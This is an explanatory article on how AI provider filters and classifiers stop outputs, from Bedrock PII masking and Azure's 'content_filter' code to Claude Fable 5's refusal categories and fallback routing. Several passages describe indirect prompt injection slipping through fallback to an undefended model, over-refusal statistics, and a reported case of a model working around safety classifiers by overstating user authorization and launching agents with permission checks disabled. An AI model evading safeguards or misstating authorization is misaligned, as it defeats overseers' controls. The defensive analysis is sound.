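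The record in the last column comes from AWS's *GuardrailPiiEntityFilter*. It lets the shop write a specific message, such as "This summary contained a bank account number", instead of a generic error.

With masking, the colleague learns most of what happened, but both accounts now have the same tag, so the colleague has to open the ticket to find out where to send the money. In a blog post, AWS shows numbered tags such as [NAME-1], which would solve this if each account received its own number. The shop could also write its own masking rule that keeps the last four digits. This may fail for payment cards, because Bedrock's filter can recognize a card number from its last four digits alone.

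Agents face a larger gap because Bedrock's filter doesn't check the results tools return to the model or the text the model passes to tools. If the support agent fetches the ticket with one tool and files the summary with another, both account numbers go through unmasked.

The shop can close part of this gap by removing the data before a tool's result reaches the model. Lee and Lee (2026) tested this on trade documents in *Subjects, Not Authors*. When the only protection was an instruction in the prompt, the protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases. When a program removed them from the tool's result, they reached it in none. But in a separate test of seven cases where the protected values appeared outside the named fields, the values reached the model every time. The buyer's account numbers are in the free text of a message, so a rule that removes only a field called "account number"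 would miss them too.

### When redaction saves the task

Redaction works well when the task doesn't depend on the personal detail. AWS gives customer service summaries as its example of when to mask, and suggests blocking for applications that answer general questions from public documents. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 265 workplace scenarios, uses the example of scheduling a meeting. The organizer needs to know that an employee is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment.

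Sometimes the task needs a detail that the model doesn't need to see. A payment program can send the refund to an account that the agent knows only as "the new account". A lookup can also check a detail from the user against the stored one without showing the stored one to the model. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a retail test. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the lookup asked for the user's street and returned an account only if the street matched, the task completion rate stayed close to what it was with a single customer.

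Redaction tools can also miss names. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), a study of software that hides race-related information from prosecutors, found that OpenAI's Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of cases and Microsoft's Presidio in 71.3%. This measure is strict, since one missed name counts against the whole case, but one name can be enough to identify someone. The researchers were comparing these tools with their own.

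Personal details that don't look like identifiers are even harder to detect. Bedrock's built-in list covers names, addresses and many kinds of number, but has no type for a miscarriage or a family estrangement. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave five commercial assistants invented personal details, then tested what the assistants revealed later. When Gemini wrote emails to third parties in one test, it disclosed 71% of the details at least once, including health information, but mostly protected identifiers.

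### The user's own data, retries and logs

A privacy filter sometimes protects the user's own information. In the support example, the buyer supplied both account numbers and wants the shop to use them. Jarin and colleagues also questioned the assistants from the same accounts that had provided the details. The assistants cited a privacy or safety policy most often for identifiers (31.3%) and least often for preferences (4.8%).

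The study treats withholding information as protection and doesn't label any of these refusals needless. Some caution is reasonable because several people may share an account. But when the details are the user's own, confirming their identity would be better than refusing. This is an argument rather than a finding of the study, which didn't measure how such refusals affect users.

Retrying with another provider can expose the buyer's data to more companies. By the time Gemini stops the summary, Google has already received the ticket. If the agent then tries two other providers, three companies have the account numbers. Each may handle them properly, but the buyer didn't agree to any of this, and the shop now has three places to check if the buyer asks it to delete the data. This risk, too, is inferred from how retries work, not from a documented incident. It suggests that an agent should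 mask the ticket before sending it anywhere else, though switching models can be reasonable after other kinds of stop.

Logs can keep private data that the filter blocks or masks. AWS lets customers record all requests and responses, and it warns in its guide to the filter that the log's input field "always contains the original, unmodified request", whatever the filter did. AWS also deliberately leaves the matched text unmasked in the filter's own record so that programs can use it. A developer who saves these records to study false positives will therefore also save any bank account numbers the filter matched. Prowler, a cloud security company, gives the example of a credit card number that the filter blocks but the log stores in plain text.

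Datadog and AWS give conflicting advice on keeping sensitive data out of logs. Datadog's *Bedrock Agent Guardrails should have the Sensitive Information filter enabled* tells customers to block the data instead of masking it. Judging by AWS's warning, blocking does not change the logged request, and AWS recommends a separate masking feature for the logs. For most monitoring, recording the type of data, the action and the time would be enough.

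### Measuring leaks and needless refusals

A model can score well on a test that counts only leaks of personal data by refusing everything, as it can on the tests on song lyrics. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, CIMemories, in which leading models inappropriately disclosed personal details at rates of up to 69%.

Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, measured both errors. They gave 15 models 117 everyday tasks in a simulated set of apps, such as sending a colleague a status update from a to-do list. Every task included items the agent had to share and items it had to withhold, so a refusal was always a failure. Four of the models show how differently they behaved:

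| Model | Shared what was needed | Leaked | Refused | Leaked when it attempted the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.6% | 62.4% | 22.2% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 leaked in a similar share of all tasks, but GPT-5.4 refused 49 of the 117 tasks and leaked in 22 of the other 68. If an update made it refuse less without improving its judgment, it would probably leak more.

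The absolute rates are higher than in ordinary use because the researchers searched for scenarios that made other models leak, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The comparison between remedies is more likely to hold. On three of the models, a separate filter that redacted each draft cut leaks from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of tasks in which the output included everything needed fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter didn't know the task, so it removed items the recipient was supposed to get. Instructions that made the agent consider what the task or recipient required reduced leaks to between 12.5% and 15.4%, and raised the share of useful answers by 16 to 23 percentage points. Masking therefore suits data that is sensitive whoever reads it, such as a bank account number, but the agent itself has to choose what to share when that depends on the recipient.

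Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) obtained much better privacy scores in *POLAR-Bench*, which used a different design. In 7,852 samples, a model received a private document, a task and a written privacy policy, and another model tried to extract the protected details. Leading models withheld over 99% of those details. The written policy may explain much of the difference, because Goel and Gurevych's agents had to work out for themselves what to withhold.

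Some models in *POLAR-Bench* withheld too much. Llama 3.3 70B withheld 98% of the protected details but shared only 75% of those the task required. Apertus 70B shared more of the required details, 82%, but withheld only 58% of the protected ones. The benchmark's overall score averages the two measures, so a model that revealed nothing or everything would score 50 out of 100. The best model scored 94.6, which shows that a model can protect data without withholding much of what the task needs.

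Memory makes it harder for an assistant to be helpful without leaking private details. *HEAMS* (2026) compared memory systems on 729 tasks. An assistant without memory leaked 1.2% of the details it should have withheld, but was helpful in 34% of tasks. An assistant with everything in its context was helpful in 95% and leaked 51% of those details. A system that recalled only what the task needed was helpful in 70% and leaked 17%. It also had the highest share of answers that were both helpful and free of leaks, at 46%.

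Private data can leak even when an AI refuses to provide it. In a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent declined to give out a Social Security number from an email, but when someone asked for the whole email, it forwarded it with the number and bank account details included. In 895 trials where a prompt tried to extract protected data, Lee and Lee found 52 answers that contained a protected value, and 27 of those were refusals that quoted the value while declining to provide it. An evaluator who counted every refusal as safe would have missed more than half of the leaks.

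## Microsoft's content filter and the single code that software reports

Gemini returns different finish reasons for copied text, personal data and hate speech. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service, returns the same finish reason, "content_filter", for every answer it blocks and gives the details in separate fields called annotations. Much of the software that connects applications to models also reports a single code, whichever provider stopped the output. An agent or dashboard that reads only that code can't distinguish an answer blocked for copying song lyrics from one blocked for containing a threat.

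### Four harm categories and several detectors

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, Azure runs both the prompt and the answer through a set of classifiers. They rate the text as safe, low, medium or high in four categories of harmful content: hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm. By default, Azure blocks anything rated medium or high. Customers can choose a different threshold for each category, and separate ones for prompts and answers, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off.

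Microsoft publishes definitions for each level. These are examples for violence:

| Severity | Example of content at this level | Default result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Technical specifications of guns | Passes |
| Low | Violence in a novel or game, without glorification | Passes |
| Medium | Historical references to genocide, without endorsement | Blocked |
| High | Terrorist propaganda | Blocked |

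The default can therefore stop a historian's work even when the classifier rates the text as Microsoft intended. The definitions also overlap, because the safe level includes violence-related terms in historical contexts.

Other classifiers give only a yes-or-no result. One detects user prompt attacks, or jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make the model break its rules. Another detects indirect attacks, which are malicious instructions hidden in a document the model reads. Two more check the model's answers for protected material, one for known text such as song lyrics and articles, and the other for source code from public repositories.

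A "content_filter" code from Azure can therefore mean recitation or a policy violation, which call for different responses. It can also mean a prompt attack, which doesn't clearly fit any of the four reasons for a stop because the detector flags how someone asks, regardless of what they request.

### What the program receives

When Azure blocks a prompt, the program receives an HTTP 400 error with the code "content_filter". A nested part of the error gives the result for each category. In one of Microsoft's examples, the prompt is rated high for hate and self-harm and medium for violence, and all three are marked as filtered. The general message at the top includes none of these categories, but does include an instruction to modify the prompt and retry. An application that passed this message on could tell someone who had written about suicide to rephrase it. If it checked the self-harm field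 instead, it could show a helpline number.

When Azure blocks an answer, the request succeeds with status 200 and the finish reason is "content_filter". The response usually contains no text, though part of a long answer may arrive. If the program requested several answers, each has its own finish reason, so one can be blocked while the others are complete. Developers therefore need two pieces of code for the same kind of content, one that handles an error and one that checks a successful response.

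The category is easy to lose at this first step. A Microsoft guide for .NET developers includes sample code that catches the error and prints only its general message. A developer who copies this code discards the category before any other company's software is involved.

The finish reason also can't show whether the filter ran. If the filter is down or too slow, Azure returns the answer unfiltered with an ordinary finish reason such as "stop" or "length". Only an error in the filter's results shows that the filter didn't check the text.

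### A French sentence labeled as sexual

Pierre-Yves (2025), in *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, reported a clear mistake by the filter. The developer wanted a French chatbot to begin by asking users whether they preferred the formal "vous" or the informal "tu", and Azure blocked the sentence as "Sexual (medium)". Pierre-Yves found false positives much more common in French than in English, but gave no counts. French is one of the eight languages on which Microsoft specifically trained and tested these classifiers.

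A Microsoft moderator replied that the models err on the side of caution and suggested adjusting the severity threshold. Blocking only sexual content rated high would let the sentence through, but also the explicit descriptions that Microsoft rates as medium, which a business would probably still want its chatbot to block. Because the label names the category, Pierre-Yves can relax that threshold and leave the others alone. If he had seen only "content_filter", he wouldn't have known which threshold to change and might have relaxed all four.

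In the same thread, Dinidu de Alwis wrote that Azure flagged half of the material for violence when he tried to summarize publications about wartime in Sri Lanka. Many of those passages could meet Microsoft's definition of medium violence. If so, the stops were over-refusals but not false positives, and de Alwis would need a different threshold, because a more accurate classifier would still flag the passages.

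### Annotate or block

Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* describes two modes that customers can choose for the attack and protected-material detectors. In filter mode, Azure withholds the content it flags, and in annotate mode it returns the content with a record of what it detected. Customers can also have content in the four harm categories annotated without being blocked, but again only with Microsoft's approval.

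Microsoft's example of annotate mode shows an answer that matched public code. The code detector sets "detected" to true and "filtered" to false, and the finish reason is "stop", as for any normal answer. The annotation links to a matching file on GitHub and names its license. Annotate mode would suit an agent that has to write out the GPL, because the agent would receive the text with a warning instead of an error. But the text detector returns no link or license, so the agent would still have to confirm that copying was allowed.

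The choice of mode can have legal consequences. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers who meet certain conditions against copyright claims over a model's output. According to Microsoft's documentation, coverage may require customers to use the code detector and comply with any license it cites. A customer who turns the detector off to avoid interruptions may therefore lose the protection, and one who chooses annotate mode is responsible for following the cited licenses.

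Suppose a company's agent writes 40 lines that match a GPL project, and the company plans to sell the program without publishing its source. In filter mode, the agent has to write something else. In annotate mode, it receives the code and the license name, and somebody has to notice that the license conflicts with the plan. Microsoft strongly recommends displaying the citation next to the code, but an agent that writes directly to a file displays nothing. It should save the citation with the file or ask a person to review the match, and it can do either only if its software has kept the annotation.

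### How gateways and telemetry translate reasons

Many applications reach models through a gateway, software that sends requests to different providers through one interface. OpenRouter is a commercial gateway, and LiteLLM is an open-source one that companies can run themselves. Both translate each provider's finish reason into one of a small set of values based on OpenAI's. In OpenAI's *Class CompletionChoice.FinishReason*, "content_filter" means that OpenAI omitted content because its filters flagged it, and the definition doesn't distinguish between reasons for flagging.

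LiteLLM's *Output* lists "stop", "length", "tool_calls", "function_call" and "content_filter" as its five shared values. OpenRouter has "error" in place of "function_call". Neither page shows which value each of Gemini's reasons becomes. But "content_filter" is the only shared value for blocked content, so RECITATION, SPII (sensitive personal information) and SAFETY probably all become "content_filter". Some other open-source libraries merge RECITATION and SAFETY this way. Developers should still test the translation, because LiteLLM turns Gemini's MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL, which means the model botched a request to use a tool, into "stop", the value for a normal ending.

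Software may then record the finish reason in telemetry, the records it keeps of its own operation. OpenTelemetry is an open standard that lets monitoring products from different companies read the same records. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* defines a field for finish reasons as a list of strings, one for each answer, with no fixed set of values. OpenTelemetry's Python code lists five standard values, including "content_filter", but accepts any other string.

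The three Gemini stops would then appear as follows, if the gateways translate them as expected:

| Layer | Copied text | Personal data | Hate speech | Where the original reason is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | RECITATION | SPII | SAFETY | The finish reason |
| OpenRouter | content_filter | content_filter | content_filter | A second field, native_finish_reason |
| LiteLLM | content_filter | content_filter | content_filter | native_finish_reason, among the provider-specific fields |
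| OpenTelemetry | Any string the application records | Any string the application records | Any string the application records | No standard field |

The extra fields help much less with Azure, because its own finish reason is already "content_filter". LiteLLM leaves its native field unset when the provider's value matches the shared one. The useful details are in Azure's annotations, so a developer has to check that the gateway passes those on too.

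Telemetry can also record similar stops in different places. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a failed call should have an error type, such as the provider's error code or the name of the exception. Azure reports a blocked prompt as a failed call and a blocked answer as a successful one, so the prompt appears under error types and the answer under finish reasons, even if both contained the same insult. A chart of finish reasons alone would omit the blocked prompts.

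### One recitation stop on its way to a dashboard

Suppose a company's agent summarizes leases with Gemini. It calls Gemini through LiteLLM and records each call with OpenTelemetry. A recitation stop would pass through four steps:

1. Gemini stops partway through the summary, clears the text and returns RECITATION. A developer who called Gemini directly could see this in the program's log, as in *Gemini 3.5 Flash API returns empty output file for specific stage2_chunk requests*.
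2. LiteLLM sets the finish reason to "content_filter" and keeps RECITATION in the native field.
3. The company's telemetry code copies the finish reason into the OpenTelemetry record. If it doesn't copy the native field as well, the reason disappears here.
4. The dashboard adds one to its count of "content_filter".

An engineer investigating may not be able to read the lease either. OpenTelemetry makes recording prompts and answers optional because they are likely to contain sensitive information. This default is sensible, but it makes the short reason code more valuable, since the code may be the only evidence left.

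Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, can replace the reason with a wrong one. It can call models through LiteLLM, and it translates LiteLLM's shared values back into Gemini's vocabulary. In June 2026, *fix(models): surface empty LiteLlm streaming completions as error event*, by kevin-hs-sohn, proposed that the toolkit report an error when a streamed response ends without any text or tool call. The toolkit had been passing nothing on in these cases, so a blocked answer looked like a turn that had finished successfully. Under the proposal, the error code for an empty "content_filter" response would be SAFETY.

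Reporting an error is much better than reporting nothing. But if the original reason was RECITATION, the label would be false, and a developer who trusted it would adjust Gemini's safety thresholds, which have no effect on recitation. The mislabeling happens because the intermediate step converts both RECITATION and SAFETY to "content_filter", and the toolkit can't tell from that value which one it was.

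### Fallbacks triggered by the merged code

Software also acts on the merged reason. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes rules that send a failed request to another model. Developers can set one rule for prompts that are too long, one for content-policy violations and one for all remaining errors. LiteLLM translates providers' policy errors into a single type, ContentPolicyViolationError. Its documentation gives the example of switching from Azure to Anthropic when this error occurs.

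A single rule that sends every stopped prompt to another provider suits some stops far better than others. It would help Pierre-Yves's chatbot, because another provider's filter probably wouldn't flag a question about forms of address as sexual. If the prompt contained bank details, the rule would send them to a second company. If the agent needed the exact text of a license, the second model might hit another copyright filter, and copying the file would be more reliable.

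The most dangerous case is an indirect attack. Suppose an agent on Azure reads a web page with a hidden instruction to email the user's files to a stranger, and Azure's detector blocks the request. If LiteLLM treats this block like other policy errors, it will send the same page to the fallback model. That model may have no such detector and could follow the instruction, even though Azure was right to block the request. This scenario is inferred from how the rules work. A developer could prevent it by checking Azure's annotation first and never falling back after a detected attack.

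The same annotation can also expose a bug that a fallback would hide. *Fix unintended user message text that triggers content filters* (KrshnKush, 2026) traced a series of Azure errors to a message that Google's Agent Development Kit added in the user's name after a tool call: "Handle the requests as specified in the System Instruction." Azure flagged this sentence as a jailbreak, and KrshnKush proposed a more neutral one. Rewording was the right repair because there was no attack, whereas an agent that rewords a real attack until it passes is helping the attacker.

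With a content-policy fallback, another provider might have answered every one of these requests, and the company might never have found the bug. LiteLLM's log records how many fallbacks a request needed and which model the application first requested. These two fields show that something is wrong with the first model, but not why.

Fallback has a drawback for agents even when the new model answers. Some providers return a model's reasoning in encrypted form so that the model can continue from it on the next turn. A different provider can't decrypt that reasoning, so LiteLLM drops it, though it sometimes keeps a readable summary. An agent that switches models halfway through a long job because of one badly phrased sentence may have to work out again why it chose its current approach.

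Content-policy fallbacks respond to errors. Azure returns an error when it blocks a prompt but not when it blocks an answer, so developers should test whether their fallback covers both. Model refusals are ordinary text, so they need another rule. LiteLLM lets developers write one that searches the answer for certain words. Its example looks for "i don't think i can answer", but as written it is case-sensitive and would miss a refusal that began with a capital "I".

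### The case for one code, and the cost of keeping two

A shared code spares developers from writing and updating a branch for every label. Even a program that uses only Gemini and Azure can encounter 13 labels: five Gemini finish reasons that can indicate a stop, four Azure harm categories and four Azure detectors.

Original codes aren't always easier to understand, either. In the forum thread *How to translate "finish_reason": 4 from GenerateContentResponse into something meaningful?*, a developer received only the number 4 from Gemini, and another user had to look in Google's source code to find that it meant RECITATION. "content_filter" would have been clearer to the developer, though less specific.

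A program can have these advantages and still keep the original reason. It can use the shared code as its default and keep a short table of exceptions, such as "copy the file" for RECITATION and "mask the data" for SPII. It handles any other label the default way. The developer still has to maintain and test the table, but a missing entry does no more harm than having no table.

Some frameworks keep the provider's original code by using it as the finish reason. Koog, a framework for building agents, offers standard values for telemetry in its *FinishReasonType*, along with a custom type for the provider's own wording. A reviewer of a code contribution by Deriverx2 suggested five shared values while allowing any other string. This preserves the detail, but if one application records RECITATION and another records "content_filter", a search for "content_filter" will miss the first application's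 records. Storing the shared code and the original code in separate fields avoids this problem, because the dashboard can count the shared code and an engineer can then group the results by the original.

Storing the original reason takes little space. As plain text, the name of OpenRouter's native field and the value RECITATION take up about 35 bytes, or 35 megabytes for a million responses before compression. Getting vendors to agree on a common field is harder. OpenTelemetry only recommends recording finish reasons and still marks its conventions for generative AI as under development. Until those conventions include a field for the original reason, each company has to create its own, and monitoring products won't recognize that field unless they are configured to.

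The reason itself can be private too. A log entry that links "self_harm" to an identifiable conversation discloses something about a person's health, even if the log omits the conversation's text. Azure customers who save annotations should therefore limit who can read them and how long they are kept. Daily totals for each category, without conversation identifiers, are usually enough for a dashboard.

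## How Claude Fable 5 refuses requests about dangerous capabilities

Claude Fable 5 returns the same code for every classifier refusal, much as Azure does for blocked answers. A separate category field gives the reason for the refusal, such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic uses the category to choose another model to answer the request and to decide whether the customer pays for the refusal.

Fable 5 was the first publicly available model in Mythos, Anthropic's most capable class. When it launched on June 9, 2026, Anthropic also gave a small group of cyberdefenders the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Mythos 5. Fable 5 needs its classifiers because the underlying model can do much of what they block.

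### A refused request

A company might ask Fable 5 for a working exploit against its own web server to find out how serious a flaw is. If a classifier flags the request before the model writes anything, the response has the stop reason "refusal", the category "cyber" and the explanation "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm."

An application can show the explanation to users, but its code shouldn't depend on the wording. The launch-day guide by Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, has a different example, which mentions "violative cyber content" and Anthropic's usage policy. Code that searched for the word "violative" would miss the refusal above. The category is easier for a program to use, because it is either empty or one of five short values:

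| Category | What the request could do | Whom the refusal mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Help someone build malware, exploits or other attack tools | The public |
| bio | Help someone cause biological harm, for example with dangerous lab methods | The public |
| frontier_llm | Help someone develop a competing AI model | Anthropic and, by its account, US national security |
| reasoning_extraction | Make the model write out its internal reasoning | Anthropic, and the public if a copied model lacks safeguards |
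| general_harms | Break another part of Anthropic's usage policy | Depends on the rule |

The first two categories are capability hazards, and general_harms is for policy violations. The other two, frontier_llm and reasoning_extraction, don't fit any of the four usual reasons for a stop, because they protect Anthropic's business at least in part. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict the use of Claude to develop competing models, and frontier_llm enforces that restriction for tasks such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. The reasoning_extraction category targets distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Anthropic argues that distillation could spread near-frontier abilities without the safeguards. That is plausible, but a company with no safety concerns would also want to stop competitors from copying its model. A refusal in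 either category therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the user's request was dangerous.

Something other than the user's request may have triggered the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. An agent repairing a billing program could open a web page about malware and get a "cyber" refusal. The user, who asked only about billing, won't understand the refusal unless the agent reports what it had just read.

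### How fallback works

Fallback is on by default in Anthropic's own apps. API customers have to turn it on, most simply by setting the "fallbacks" parameter to "default". The company's exploit request would then go through these steps:

1. The classifier refuses the request and reports the category "cyber".
2. The API looks up the model that Anthropic recommends for that category.
3. It sends the same request to that model, which may answer or may refuse under its own safeguards.
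4. The response names the model that answered. A marker shows where one model took over from the other and which category caused the switch.
5. For about an hour, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the second model, as long as they also have fallback turned on.

In the apps, Anthropic sends cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology and chemistry requests to the newer Opus 5. It doesn't publish the API's routing for each model. Anthropic says it sets safeguards for each model and category according to the model's capability. Sending all these requests to a single "next-best model" would be simpler, but that model could be too capable in some subjects.

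The fifth step saves time because the flagged text is still in the conversation, and Fable 5 would probably refuse again on every turn. But it can also leave a user who asks one question about snake venom on a weaker model for the next thirty questions about taxes. Users can switch back manually in the apps. The original question may trigger the classifier again if it is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing it first.

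Later answers from the second model have no marker, because no model refused on those turns. The usage record still shows which model answered, but not why. To explain at the end of a job why Opus did most of the work, an agent therefore has to save the category when the switch occurs.

If the classifier interrupts a streaming answer, the second model receives the text so far and continues from it. Tool calls from before the switch don't carry over, and developers have to remove them from the conversation before the next turn. If the answer isn't streaming, the second model starts over without the first model's partial answer.

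When a job uses several agents, fallback has to be on for each agent's requests, and a refusal switches only the agent that received it to the fallback model. Fable 5 might then write most of a program while Opus reviews its security code, and the program's owner would probably want to know that.

A refusal can also reach the developer because of a capacity problem. If the second model is overloaded or the customer has reached its rate limit, the API returns Fable 5's refusal with the name of a model to retry directly. The agent should then wait and try that model, since that model has not refused the request.

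### When the prompt has to change

Anthropic recommends no fallback model for reasoning_extraction, so the default setting leaves the refusal in place. A harmless application can easily trigger this refusal. For example, a developer using Fable 5 to review leases might ask for a structured answer with a "reasoning" field to check how the model reached each conclusion. Anthropic lists such fields among the common causes.

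Instead, the developer can ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind each conclusion, or read the API's separate summary of the model's thinking. The wording that caused the refusal may be in the application's standing instructions or a tool description. An agent usually can't edit those, so it should stop retrying and report the category to the developer.

Changing the prompt is the right response here because the developer can get what the application needs in another form. It would be wrong for an agent to reword the exploit request until the classifier missed it, which is a realistic concern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases, and others in which the model launched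 agents with permission checks disabled, made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. The model was trying to finish the user's task, and an instruction to "try another approach" after any refusal would encourage the same behavior.

### Should a program use the category?

Anthropic tells developers to base their code on the stop reason rather than the category, yet its own default routing depends on the category. The advice is sound because the category can be empty. A program that handled only "cyber" and "bio" could treat an uncategorized refusal as a finished answer with no text.

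An empty category may also mean that no classifier was involved. Bricken and colleagues write that when Fable 5 itself declines a request, the response has the same stop reason as a classifier block, and that the category identifies a classifier's involvement. In 2025 Anthropic described a model's own refusals as ordinary text, so developers should be ready for both.

Anthropic is also better placed than its customers to rely on the category, because it can add a category and update its routing on the same day, while a developer may not notice the change for months. Developers who use the default routing don't have to maintain their own list of models.

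But the routing only chooses a model. It can't rewrite a prompt that asks for reasoning, or tell a security researcher how to get permission for the work. A program can do both safely if it checks for the stop reason "refusal" first and then uses the category for a few exceptions:

- After reasoning_extraction, it asks the developer to change the prompt.
- After "cyber", it uses the fallback model. If that model refuses too, it tells the user about Anthropic's verification program for security work.
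- After any other category, or none, it tries the fallback model once and then reports the refusal.

With this design, an empty or unfamiliar category causes at most one extra request. Anthropic's format also allows an empty category in the marker for a switch between models.

### The silent downgrade

When Fable 5 launched, its safeguard against AI development made the model answer some requests less effectively, without refusing them or telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, its report on safety tests and safeguards. The passage quoted by Willison (2026) gave building the infrastructure to train a large model as an example of such a request, and said Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quoted the methods: changing the prompt, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity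 while it runs) and fine-tuning a small number of the model's parameters.

Anthropic expected this safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on those organizations could be large. If they sent only 0.1% of the traffic, the safeguard would weaken the responses to about 30% of their requests. The real share was likely lower, because organizations that develop AI probably send far more traffic than average.

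Objections began within hours. In Goldman (2026), *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, said that losing access for his work in an underhand way was "appalling." Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, said the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical research that depends on AI. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported fears that the restrictions, and especially the secrecy, would hold back academic research.

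Critics disagreed about whether secrecy was the main problem. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else, so making the safeguard visible would not satisfy him. He proposed that the leading lab instead let others use its best model for this research and stop doing so itself. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from developing frontier models with Fable 5, even if some of those reasons were competitive. He regarded the secrecy as the serious mistake.

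Anthropic changed its policy the day after the launch. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson apologized and said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that the API would give a reason. Anthropic kept the restriction, citing its terms of service and the need to stop adversaries from using Claude to optimize their chips. By June 11 it had revised the system card, and it recorded the change in the card's changelog. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to remove the whole category of refusals.

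In a statement that Willison quoted, Anthropic explained why it originally chose invisible safeguards. It said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time, while invisible ones can have a narrower target and produce very few false positives. This makes sense technically, because someone who sees every refusal can change the request a little at a time until one gets through. A visible classifier therefore also has to block the harmless requests just outside its target. This kind of search is much harder when users can't see that the classifier has fired.

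Secretly weakening answers still harmed honest users too much. A researcher who gets deliberately weakened code might test it for weeks and conclude that a sound method doesn't work, whereas after a refusal they could switch to another tool that afternoon. It would also have misled evaluators, who would count a weakened answer as a lack of ability rather than a refusal. Anthropic could have reported refusals without explaining exactly what triggered them, which would have kept some protection against probing while withholding much less from users.

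### From resetting the conversation to routing by category

The frontier_llm category didn't exist on launch day. Anthropic added it when it made the safeguard visible, and later added general_harms. Its advice on what to do after a refusal changed over the same period:

| Date and models | Reasons for refusal | Anthropic's advice |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, Claude 4 models | Not given | Remove or change the refused turn before continuing |
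| Late 2025, Sonnet 4.5 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Avoid text that triggers the filter, or retry on Sonnet 4 |
| June 9, 2026, Fable 5 | cyber, bio, reasoning_extraction | Retry on Opus 4.8 |
| Mid-June 2026, Fable 5 | The same three and frontier_llm | Retry on up to three models that the developer names |
| November 2026, Fable 5.2 and others | The same four and general_harms | Retry on another model, but change the prompt after reasoning_extraction |

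Under Anthropic's first advice, from 2025, removing the flagged text let the model answer the next question, but the user still had no answer to the one it had refused. The response also gave no reason for the refusal, so developers had to write a message for users without knowing what had gone wrong.

The filters on Sonnet 4.5 covered only weapons, so the reason for a stop was clear, but unexpected text could trigger them. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns that git commit hashes and other encoded text can do so because they resemble attempts to disguise a request. A commit hash is the string of letters and digits that identifies a saved version of a program. Coding agents read these hashes constantly, so an agent listing recent changes to a website could trigger a filter against weapons of mass destruction. Removing the hashes was a sensible remedy because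 they had nothing to do with weapons.

Fable 5's first guide treated all three categories alike. Bricken and colleagues wrote that the category could help developers refine their choice of fallback model, but the automatic feature supported only Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's mid-June documentation, the marker for a switch listed the two models but not the reason. Anthropic has since added the category to the marker and begun routing by it. Because Anthropic has the most information about these refusals, its steady move toward treating them differently is some evidence that a single response worked poorly.

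Anthropic gives the same retry advice for Fable 5.2 as for the earlier Fable models, including the exception for reasoning_extraction. The sample code on the same page still suggests rephrasing after any refusal. Rephrasing is appropriate for reasoning_extraction refusals, but a developer who built this rule into a security agent would automate the search for a way past the classifier.

### How often the classifiers are wrong

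At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This fallback rate includes both correct blocks and false positives. It also counts sessions, which may each contain many requests. If a session had 20 requests, each equally likely to trigger a classifier, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

Research on constitutional classifiers, the design behind Anthropic's filters, reports lower rates for a narrower task. Developers write rules for what such a classifier should allow and block, then train it on examples generated from those rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that the system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later version. Both systems were built mainly to stop help with weapons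 of mass destruction, whereas Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity and almost all of biology.

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers broad. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway, to reduce the chance that a harmful one gets through. This margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The larger margin let Anthropic release the model earlier, since it estimates that waiting for better biology safeguards would have taken weeks or months.

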